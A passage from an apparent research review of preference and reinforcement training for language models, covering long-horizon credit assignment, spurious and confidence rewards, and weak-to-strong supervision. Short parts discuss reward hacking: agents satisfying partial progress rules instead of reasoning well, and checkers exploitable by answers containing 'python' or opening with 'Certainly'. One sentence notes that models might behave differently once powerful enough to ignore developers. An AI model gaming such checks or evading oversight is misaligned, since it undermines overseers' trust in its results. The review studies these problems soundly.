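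The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same intermediate situation. If a learned reward overrates one way of reaching that situation, it will get the attempt's total wrong unless the rest of the attempt contains an opposite error. Those errors can't keep canceling out, because the different beginnings and endings can be combined in many ways. Getting the totals right therefore limits how wrong the reward can be about each part of an attempt.

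The theorem mainly assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward is among the functions the learner searches over, and that the data cover the individual actions a good policy would take. This last condition is much weaker than requiring the data to cover whole attempts. Suppose a perfect policy makes 20 correct choices and the data contain each correct choice half the time, whatever came before. Each choice is twice as common under the perfect policy as in the data, but the complete sequence is about a million times as common.

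Jia and colleagues extend the result to preferences and DPO. With comparisons, the bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. When one output is far better than another, evaluators almost always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

The researchers acknowledge a bigger problem for language models. DPO usually treats each token as an action and all the text so far as the situation. Two answers that differ in their first word therefore never reach the same situation again, and the advantage over covering whole attempts essentially disappears. The theorem fits a robot better, because a robot can reach the same position by many routes.

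It matters even more whether the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that if it is, learning from outcomes remains manageable, and comparisons scale about as well with the number of steps as numerical scores do. If an attempt succeeds only when every step does, learning from past data can take around 2^H attempts for a task of H steps, or about a million for 20 steps, even when nothing is random and the data covers every individual action well.

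A summed score reflects partial success, whereas an all-or-nothing score is zero for nearly every attempt. Long reasoning tasks require many steps to all go right, so the pessimistic result is more relevant to them when the only feedback is whether the task succeeded.

This result is a worst case, however, because the learner in the proof knows nothing about the steps in advance, while a pretrained model usually starts with much better than even odds of getting each one right. Comparisons that reflect partial progress would also make the problem more like the additive one.

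Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that outcome feedback, including preferences, can be efficient when the model makes new attempts during training. But they also construct two-step problems where outcome feedback requires exponentially more attempts than step-by-step feedback. The cause in these problems is how complicated the reward is, so the number of steps can't fully explain why outcome feedback fails.

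*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a similar limit on computation. If an algorithm can only sample from the reference model and score finished outputs, it may need a number of attempts roughly proportional to how rare good outputs are.

### Training on gradually longer chains

Starting with shorter tasks can make good outputs less rare. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues built long problems by chaining questions from GSM8K. For example, the answer to the first question might be someone's earnings, which determine the price of a wallet in the second. They rewarded the model only if its final answer was right.

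One study trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. It compared this with using the same amount of computation to train only on single problems, only on chains of five, or on a random mixture of lengths.

| Training | 1 problem (%) | 2 (%) | 3 (%) | 4 (%) | 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
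| Chains of five | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mixture | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its mistakes had been independent, as calculations of compounding errors usually assume, it would have solved about 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35% and 20%. The researchers think chains require extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Chaining may also produce awkward numbers that make the arithmetic harder.

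Training on single problems barely improved the model's performance on chains, and training only on the longest chains made it worse at them. Both results make sense if the model needs practice connecting steps but must also succeed often enough to learn from that practice.

In the paper's simplified analysis of this process, the strength of the training signal is proportional to the number of attempts times the success rate. If a model gets each of 10 steps right half the time, about 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each extra step halves that again. The number of attempts needed to train directly on the full task therefore grows exponentially with its length. If the task is lengthened gradually, a model that has already mastered nine steps usually reaches the tenth, so the number of attempts per update only has to grow in proportion to the length. Rewarding every step reduces the number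 of attempts by about as much, so a good sequence of tasks can substitute for process feedback.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. Accuracy on propositional logic rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, although accuracy on geometry fell slightly. The model still solved fewer than one in ten of the five-problem chains.

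The method also needs shorter versions of the task. School math problems are easy to chain together, but it's less obvious what a three-step version of a year-long research project would be. The rewards came from known answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether people's comparisons would work equally well.

### Crediting progress in agent tasks

A program can often check an agent's work partway through a task, which provides another source of feedback. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent carries out a user's requests. Automatic checks determine whether each task succeeded. *ProCredit* ran the same checks after every turn and rewarded any increase in the share passed.

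In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks an agent to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the other alarms. Suppose the task has three checks. The agent reads the list of alarms, changes the time, and turns off the gym alarm, but stops before turning off the work alarm. An outcome reward gives it zero, the same as an agent that did nothing. With the researchers' settings, each newly passed check earns 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17.

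A turn gets credit for all the progress made from that point on, so reading the list and changing the time each get 0.33, turning off the gym alarm gets 0.17, and stopping gets zero. Training then compares these numbers with the average over all attempts at the task. This method gives credit to useful preparation such as reading the list, but a pointless lookup at the start would get the same credit.

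The next table shows the share of test tasks completed by Qwen models of three sizes.

| Training | 4B (%) | 9B (%) | 35B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 19.5 | 37.3 |
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Best outcome-only method | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Outcome plus total progress | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Progress credited turn by turn | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |

Most of the improvement came from outcome rewards alone, even though the tasks involve many turns. Crediting each turn added 4 points for the smallest model and almost nothing for the largest, compared with the best outcome-only result for each. On a harder test set with unfamiliar apps, the largest model gained 1 to 2 points.

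Adding total progress to an attempt's overall score, without crediting particular turns, gave no consistent benefit. The benefit came from using information about when progress occurred. The lack of benefit from total progress makes it less certain that preferring the failed attempt that got further would help much in practice. But these models completed a fair proportion of tasks before training, and ranking failures should matter most when nearly every attempt fails.

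Many tasks have no checks that a program can run partway through. *Self-Credit* (2026) lists some alternatives, including models that estimate the value of each step and extra attempts started from intermediate points, but these usually require either more computation or information that isn't available at that stage of the task. Developers can also write rules for what counts as progress. *PBSD* (2026) warns that if such a rule captures only part of what makes an attempt useful, agents may learn to satisfy the rule instead of gathering evidence and reasoning well.

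### Preferences over whole conversations

Conversations are the best test of preference training over several steps, because the quality of a reply can depend on how the conversation continues. Standard preference datasets aren't designed for this. According to *MUSIC* (2025), they mostly compare single exchanges, or longer conversations that differ only in the last reply.

Shani and colleagues trained a model to teach a simulated student, using comparisons either of whole lessons or of individual replies. With a 770-million-parameter model, RLHF on whole lessons beat RLHF on single replies 55% of the time. A new method, which trains the model to beat its own current lessons without assigning each lesson a fixed reward, beat RLHF on single replies 72% of the time. In a second task, selling a car, the new method learned from preferences and got about as high a price as ordinary reinforcement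 learning trained on the price itself (58.6 and 58.4 on the researchers' scale). Comparisons of finished conversations evidently gave the model the information it needed.

The preferences came from a language model in the teaching task and from a formula based on sale prices in the other task, so neither experiment tests how well people can compare long conversations.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses branching to estimate how much a reply affects the final reward. The model holds a conversation, returns to an earlier turn, gives a different reply and continues to the end. Since the two conversations are the same up to that turn, the difference in their final rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference in value between the two replies. A single estimate is noisy because the later turns can differ too.

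The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a larger one simulating the user for up to five turns. GPT-4 judged the results against the original model. The next table compares training variants with similar updates but different data.

| Conversations used in training | Average win rate (%) | Win rate at turn 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old history, old final replies | 46.7 | 42.2 |
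| Old history, new final replies | 51.5 | 48.4 |
| New history, new final replies | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| New history, branching at any turn | 56.3 | 59.4 |

Training on old conversations made the model worse. Most of the difference between the first and last rows came from training on conversations the current model had produced. Branching added about 2 points on average, and the difference at turn 5 could be chance, since each win rate comes from 500 conversations. Failures on long conversations can therefore look like a credit assignment problem when the main cause is offline data.

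How well training on simulated conversations works can also depend on how the simulated user was trained. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained 3-billion-parameter assistants on conversations of up to five turns, with model judges scoring each conversation at the end. When an ordinary language model played the user, the assistant's training reward rose, but 283 people who tried the assistants preferred it to the original only 50.6% of the time. When a simulator first trained on real users' messages played the user, people preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time.

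On a separate benchmark, the more realistic simulator helped most with creative writing, role-playing and editing, and made no clear difference to mathematics or coding. How a user responds affects whether a draft suits them, but not whether a calculation is correct.

### What current agents show

By late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. So it's no longer plausible that training generally fails on long tasks, though preference training in particular might still fail on them.

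A task that takes a person a day may also allow mistakes to be fixed along the way. A software agent, for example, can run tests, read the error messages and undo a bad change, so many of its mistakes don't affect the final result. A task with the same number of steps but no way to notice mistakes could be much harder.

The leading developers don't publish full training recipes, so it's hard to say how much each kind of feedback contributed. Published research suggests that programmatic checks contributed most. Ma and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with these checks as a common way to train agents for long tasks, and it produced most of the improvement in their experiments. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, calls credit assignment and feedback on intermediate steps the field's central technical problem, because a single reward at the end gives a sparser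 and noisier signal for each step as tasks get longer.

Preferences probably still helped, for example by teaching models to follow instructions before they started on long tasks. They may also improve qualities that tests don't cover, such as how readable code is. But when experiments used preferences as the main signal for a whole multi-step task, the tasks were conversations of about ten turns or fewer, mostly with models playing the users and the judges.

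## How well the four properties explain results across tasks

If the four properties explain where preference training works, tasks that rate well on all four should improve a lot, and tasks that rate badly should barely improve. The next table tests this on ten tasks. Half the rows come from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), who trained one model and tested it on 11 benchmarks. The scores in those rows are out of 100.

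The ratings are rough judgments. High expertise, high checkability and a short horizon should help. High entropy should help if the outputs also differ in quality.

| Task | Expertise | Checkability | Entropy | Horizon | Reported effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful story continuations | High | High | High | Short | Preferred to the original model's 88% of the time | Ziegler and colleagues |
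| Summaries of Reddit posts | High | Medium | High | Short | Preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time (43% for a larger imitation-trained model) | Stiennon and colleagues |
| General chat | Medium | Medium | High | Short | 44.2 → 54.4 | Ivison and colleagues |
| Safe answers and refusals | Medium | High | Low | Short | 91.8 → 91.8 | Ivison and colleagues |
| Factual recall | Medium | Low | Low | Short | 55.4 → 56.0 | Ivison and colleagues |
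| School mathematics | Medium | High | Low | Medium | 46.0 → 53.0 | Ivison and colleagues |
| Short programs | Medium | High | Low | Medium | 45.1 → 47.7 | Ivison and colleagues |
| Competition programs | Low | Medium | Low | Long | Approval rose 14.3 points, correctness barely changed | Wen and colleagues |
| Short stories | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Preferred to the original model's 70.5% of the time | Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues |
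| Health questions | Medium | Medium | High | Short | Rubric score rose from 0.16 to 0.34 | Plesner and colleagues |

Psychotherapy is missing because Jafari and colleagues measured how much psychiatrists disagree but didn't train a model on their ratings. Long factual answers are missing too. The models of Ouyang and colleagues made up information about half as often as GPT-3, but they had also learned from human demonstrations, so the improvement may not be due to preference training.

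The four properties explain the results for the tasks with the highest and lowest ratings. Cheerful continuations rate well on all four and improved a lot, while competition programs rate well on none and hardly became more correct. The properties explain the results for tasks in between less well. School mathematics and short programs have identical ratings, but training removed 13% of the model's errors in mathematics and only 5% in programming.

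Each property also gets some cases wrong:

- **Expertise:** A larger reward model, which was better at picking good answers, improved school mathematics but barely changed anything else.
- **Checkability:** Nobody can easily score a story's plot, but the stories improved. Refusals are easy to check and didn't.
- **Entropy:** School mathematics has one right answer per question and still improved.
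- **Horizon:** Factual recall takes hardly any reasoning steps, but it barely improved. Agents in simulated apps improved enormously on tasks with many steps, though they learned from programmatic checks and not from preferences.

### Problems with the comparison

The four properties tend to occur together. Mathematics and programming are easy to check, have few acceptable answers and take several dependent steps, while chat and storytelling are the opposite on all three. Ten tasks are too few to separate the effects of four overlapping properties. If mathematics improves less than chat, for example, the table can't show whether the narrow range of answers or the larger number of dependent steps is responsible.

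The effects are also measured on different scales. Suppose a trained model answers 7 more of 100 mathematics questions correctly and gets no new ones wrong. If evaluators care only about correctness, it wins 7 comparisons with the original model and ties 93. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 53.5%. This is much lower than the 88% for cheerful continuations, but a model can reach 88% by making nearly every answer slightly more cheerful.

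Some checkability ratings depend on who does the checking. People can check school mathematics with an answer key and programs with unit tests, but the reward model that Ivison and colleagues used had neither. Mathematics and programming were therefore less checkable in training than their ratings suggest.

A different measure of success could also change the result for health questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes an experiment that trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong judge. Judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

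Finally, researchers publish failures less often than successes. The review *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025) mentions this bias in comparisons with supervised training. A table built from published results probably makes preference training look better than it is, especially on tasks that researchers tried once and dropped.

### Data, algorithms and reward models

Ivison and colleagues avoid several of these problems because they started every run from the same model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 already trained to follow instructions. They trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets, compared DPO with PPO on five of them, and tried larger reward models. These experiments also test two rival explanations, that results depend mainly on data quality or mainly on the choice of algorithm.

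| Category | Before | Range after DPO on 14 datasets | PPO minus DPO (average) | 70B minus 13B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 55.4 | 54.7 to 55.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 46.0 to 50.9 | +1.3 | +1.9 |
| Programming | 45.1 | 37.7 to 46.6 | +2.9 | −0.4 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 54.7 to 69.3 | −2.5 | +0.8 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 58.1 to 93.1 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Chat | 44.2 | 43.4 to 52.8 | +0.1 | +1.4 |

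Ivison and colleagues concluded that data quality mattered most, followed by the algorithm and then the reward model. The table somewhat exaggerates how much more data mattered than the algorithm, because the best and worst of 14 datasets will usually be further apart than the averages of two algorithms. But the choice of data could clearly decide whether training helped or hurt. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena cut the safety score by more than 30 points, and the researchers suspect that the site's volunteers prefer more toxic answers. Data quality therefore partly overlaps with the four properties, since it depends in part on whether evaluators reward the right thing.

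Data quality can't explain the results for factual recall, which stayed within 1 point of its starting score on all 14 datasets. Truthfulness, which here means avoiding popular misconceptions, rose by almost 13 points on the best dataset. The pattern was similar when the researchers repeated their best recipe with Llama 3. Truthfulness and chat each rose by more than 13 points, while factual recall rose by 0.5 and programming fell by 1.4.

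The larger reward model mainly improved school mathematics, raising accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%, and to 62% when the training prompts also came from GSM8K. A small reward model may already score chat responses well enough but be less able to check calculations. If so, expertise matters most on tasks that are difficult but still manageable for the evaluator. It's less clear why programming didn't improve too.

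These experiments date from 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, but newer work also finds that no single dataset is best for every task. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open language model, combined preference pairs chosen by a simple heuristic with pairs judged by GPT, and the two kinds improved performance on different tasks. The best number of pairs also differed between tasks, and training past that number made performance worse.

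### What the base model already contains

The main alternative to the four-property explanation is that results depend on what the base model learned in pretraining. On this view, preference training mostly makes existing behavior more common, and the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes much of it that way. Truthfulness could then improve because the model had already learned that the misconceptions were false, while factual recall couldn't because the model had never learned the missing facts.

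In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept the task and reward fixed and varied the amount of pretraining. They took published checkpoints of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining. They then trained each checkpoint for 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems, with rewards for correct answers.

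After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, this raised accuracy by 0.4 points on average. After 3,896 billion tokens, it raised accuracy by 79.5 points, even though that checkpoint started at 2.5%. Accuracy before training did not reliably predict the result. Two checkpoints that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

Differences in variety could explain some of this. If a model has a 3.5% chance of solving every problem, about a quarter of its groups of eight attempts will contain a success to learn from. If it always solves 3.5% of the problems and never solves the rest, its average accuracy is the same, but none of its groups will contain both successes and failures.

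But variety can't be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues also trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on the same stored answers with the same randomly assigned rewards. Over 16 runs, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With a different set of stored answers, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. So models can respond differently to identical feedback, which none of the four properties accounts for.

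### Does training only bring out existing abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches models to solve new problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models did better on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

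For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving the harder problem at least once, while the trained model can't solve it.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. The choice of training algorithm made little difference here as well. With each of the six they tried, the trained model's accuracy on one attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's accuracy with 256 attempts.

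Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) reply in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the limit comes from pass-or-fail rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single competition problem after raising, lowering or leaving unchanged the probability of the right answer. They used either a reward for the correct final answer only or one that also gave partial credit for five intermediate results.

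| Starting model | Correct before (%) | After pass-or-fail reward (%) | After partial credit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer made more likely | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Unmodified | 3.9 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Right answer made less likely | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial credit made a very large difference to the unmodified model, but that model already solved the problem about 4% of the time. It would almost certainly have solved it at least once in 128 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it already had the ability. The model that never solved the problem before training still never solved it afterward, although it earned more partial credit.

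The starting success rate doesn't fully predict the result either. In another of Clay and colleagues' experiments, a different Qwen model produced a particular film quote 3.5% of the time. A pass-or-fail reward raised that to 99.9%, while success on the mathematics problem rose from about the same starting rate to 10.2%. Reciting a quote takes no reasoning, so the difference in reasoning horizon might explain the gap, but the models and tasks differed in other ways too.

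Some researchers report progress beyond the base model's limits. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that training with correct rewards took a model past its estimated ceiling on newly generated arithmetic. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model needs some outside structure to exceed those limits.

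Preference training can succeed even if it creates no new abilities, which is the point in dispute. If a model gives good advice in 1 of 20 attempts and training raises that to 15 of 20, users get much better advice.

### Gains from random rewards

A more surprising challenge is that a model can improve even when its rewards contain no useful information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model by flipping a coin to decide whether to reward each answer. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct ones raised it by 29.1. Because random rewards produced most of the gain that correct ones did, neither evaluators' expertise nor checkability can explain most of the improvement.

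But the same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. On problems from a 2025 competition, written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the Qwen model's accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues noticed that this model often writes Python code while reasoning, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have added only about 8 points, so it can't account for most of the gain.

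Researchers disagree about the rest:

- **Clipping:** The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to the training algorithm's limit on large updates, which can make already common behavior more common. According to Gupta and Joshi, another team argues that this bias is too small to matter.
- **Memorization:** Wu and colleagues gave the Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. It completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic, random rewards brought no reliable improvement.
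- **Readiness:** Mao and colleagues did get large gains from random rewards on new problems, so memorization can't be the whole story. But the gains were erratic. At one checkpoint, four of eight runs reached 59% to 77.5% from a start of 13.5%. Across 12 checkpoints from that stage of training, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.
- **Choice of prompts:** Clay and colleagues point out that a model's most common answers are also the ones it most often gets rewarded for by chance. With 100 mathematics prompts, random rewards improved a Qwen model but cut an OLMo model's accuracy on GSM8K from 86% to about 32%. With 10,000 varied prompts, the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared.

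Some of the improvement may come from a weak starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen model did much better before training without the standard chat formatting in the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers and argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

Rewards still matter, because correct ones work more reliably and on more models. But these findings make some published results hard to interpret. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. An improvement on an old mathematics benchmark is weak evidence that a reward works unless the researchers also tried a random one. This is less of a problem for the school mathematics result of Ivison and colleagues, because they used Llama models.

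### Gains from rewarding confidence

Models can also improve when rewarded only for confidence. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers with low average token entropy, without checking whether they were correct. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on 30 competition problems from 11.0% to 27.0%. Rewarding correct formatting alone raised it to 15.6%, so formatting explains only part of the gain.

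This can work if the model already gives the right answer more often than any other. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. A simple way to make the model more confident is to square these probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1, which raises the right answer's probability to 64%. If the most common answer is wrong and the right answer is one of those at 15%, the same change lowers the right answer's probability to 9%.

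In most of these experiments, the researchers trained and tested on the same problems. The exception was GSM8K, where five of the six models improved by about 1 point or less, and three did slightly worse than with the format reward. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which performance eventually collapsed with every reward based on a model's own judgments, by around 1,000 training steps even in the most stable settings.

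The results from random and confidence rewards show that the starting model can matter as much as the task. But attributing improvement to abilities the base model already had is often too flexible an explanation, because it can be applied to any task after that task improves. A fairer test would measure pass@k on many tasks before training, then check whether it predicts which ones improve and whether adding the four properties makes the prediction more accurate.

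### Experiments that changed one property

Experiments that keep the task fixed avoid much of the confounding. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Egashira and others introduced errors into the checker for an arithmetic task. When the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python," accuracy after training was 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker. When it wrongly accepted answers that began with "Certainly," accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. Random errors mostly delayed learning.

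For random errors, the strength of the training signal is roughly proportional to

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

If a checker misjudges 40% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, J is 0.2, so learning should be slow but still go in the right direction. In another study in the survey, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a Qwen model's final accuracy on MATH500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But reversing 30%, which gives a J of 0.4, made a Llama model collapse, so even a controlled change to the checker can affect models very differently.

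The next table lists experiments that came closest to changing a single property.

| Property | What researchers changed | Result | What else may have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Size of the reward model (Ivison and colleagues) | School mathematics improved, little else did | How widely rewards varied |
| Expertise | The model that graded answers (Plesner and colleagues) | Large gains with some graders, losses with others | How widely rewards varied |
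| Checkability | Whether the checker had an exploitable error (Egashira and others) | Accuracy fell by up to 85 points | Little |
| Checkability | Whether the models could see the story (Chandna and colleagues) | Accuracy improved only with the story | The model could also find the answer more easily |
| Entropy | Probability of the right answer before training (Clay and colleagues) | A higher starting probability helped greatly with pass-or-fail rewards | The model's other knowledge |
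| Entropy | Size of the differences between rewards (Razin, Wang and colleagues) | Smaller differences slowed learning | Little |
| Horizon | Number of linked mathematics problems (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues) | Training directly on the longest chains made the model worse at them | Successes became rarer |
| Horizon and entropy | Length of summaries (Swamy and colleagues) | Online training lost most of its advantage with two-word summaries | Judging and writing became about equally simple |

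Each property can affect results when researchers change it enough. But few of these experiments used human comparisons, and none changed all four properties on the same task, so they don't show which property matters most across ordinary tasks or how the effects combine.

### Separating all four

A factorial experiment with two levels of each of the four properties would test all 16 combinations. The task could be puzzles based on invented rules, so that no model had memorized the answers and no evaluator began with an advantage. Researchers would know the correct answers but use them only to measure the results.

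The four properties could vary as follows:

- **Expertise:** Researchers randomly choose half of the evaluators for several hours of training on the rules.
- **Checkability:** Half of the comparisons come with a tool that tests each answer against some of the rules.
- **Entropy:** Fine-tuning before the experiment sets the model's success rate at either 50% or 2%.
- **Horizon:** A puzzle takes either one step or eight dependent steps.

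Longer puzzles are normally harder, so researchers would have to match success rates across lengths. If mistakes are independent, a model needs to get each step right about 92% of the time to solve half of the eight-step puzzles, and about 61% of the time to solve 2% of them. Any remaining effect of the horizon would then come from the difficulty of judging long answers or finding the step that mattered, rather than from successes being rare.

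Expertise and checkability both make evaluators more accurate, so researchers should measure that accuracy directly, along with whether evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. If these two measures predict the results equally well for trained evaluators and for evaluators given a checking tool, there's little reason to treat expertise and checkability separately when predicting success.

Repeating each combination three times with models from two families would take 96 training runs, 48 at each level of every property. If each combination needed 5,000 comparisons per family, as the cheerful continuation task did, the total would be 160,000. That would be expensive but feasible, since NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project collected at least 120,000 judgments. A few extra runs with random rewards would measure how much each model improves without useful feedback.

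The results would also test the base-model explanation. If it's right, the starting success rate and model family should explain most of the differences, and better evaluators should help little when good answers are rare. If expertise and checkability matter more, improving them should help both families at either starting rate.

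## Training on tasks beyond human competence

Most experiments on preference training depend on someone knowing the right answers, if only to measure the results. Developers now want models to do work that no person can do, where there may be no answer key and no expert to ask. Whether preference training can help on such work depends on how well people can judge the output.

### What people can still check

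People can check some outputs that they couldn't have produced. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a statement about polynomials open for more than 15 years. The conjecture implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on yes-or-no questions about random inputs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

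The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, hadn't yet understood the proof but was confident that it was correct, because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had gone through the proof and understood it (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). Aaronson also thinks people would very likely have found a proof with some more years, so the task was beyond what people had managed so far but probably not beyond human ability.

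The proof shows what is possible when answers can be checked, but it doesn't show that preference training produced the result. Developers can train a model on whether the proof checker Lean accepts its proofs, without asking anyone which of two proofs is better.

Lean checks only whether a proof is correct. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem. Aaronson noted in *Shtetl-Optimized* that this proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found the paper too badly written to read without AI help. Human comparisons could be useful here, because readers can tell which of two explanations is clearer even when they rely on Lean for correctness.

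Other outputs are too complicated for people to check without help. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A person couldn't reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it's safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Other models might help the person check these things by looking for flaws, writing tests and explaining the code piece by piece.

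For some tasks, nobody can check the outcome in time to use it in training. If a model designs a nuclear waste store that has to last 10,000 years, evaluators can compare the arguments for two designs but not the results. Developers face the same problem when they want to know how a model would behave once it was powerful enough to ignore them, because nobody can safely run that test. They have to train on situations that people can judge and hope that the model's good behavior carries over.

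### Learning from a weaker judge

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether people could supervise models much more capable than themselves. No such models existed in 2023, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model. They looked for weak-to-strong generalization, in which a model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than the supervisor.

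Researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's accuracy, the ceiling, shows how well the student could have done with a perfect supervisor.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

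gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. A student that reaches 75% has recovered (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5, or half the gap between them, while a student that only matches its supervisor has recovered none of it.

The percentage of the gap recovered can mislead when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. In one experiment from *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the supervisor scored 11.6% on the GSM8K math problems and the ceiling was 12.6%, so a chance difference of half a point in the student's score would change the gap recovered by 50 percentage points. On a commonsense benchmark, the supervisor scored 89.4%, slightly above the ceiling of 89.1%. A student that scored 90% would have beaten both, but its gap recovered would be −200%.

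Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. They tested three kinds of task:

- **Language classification:** On 22 datasets covering subjects such as ethics and commonsense reasoning, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap.
- **Chess puzzles:** Students recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only a little weaker, but almost none with the smallest supervisors.
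- **Reward modeling:** On comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

The reward modeling result matters most for preference training, because fitting a reward model is the first step of RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. But they didn't train a policy, and a reward model's accuracy imperfectly predicts how well a policy trained with it will perform. The correct labels in this task were also human preferences, so the experiment measured how well student models learned what people prefer rather than what is true.

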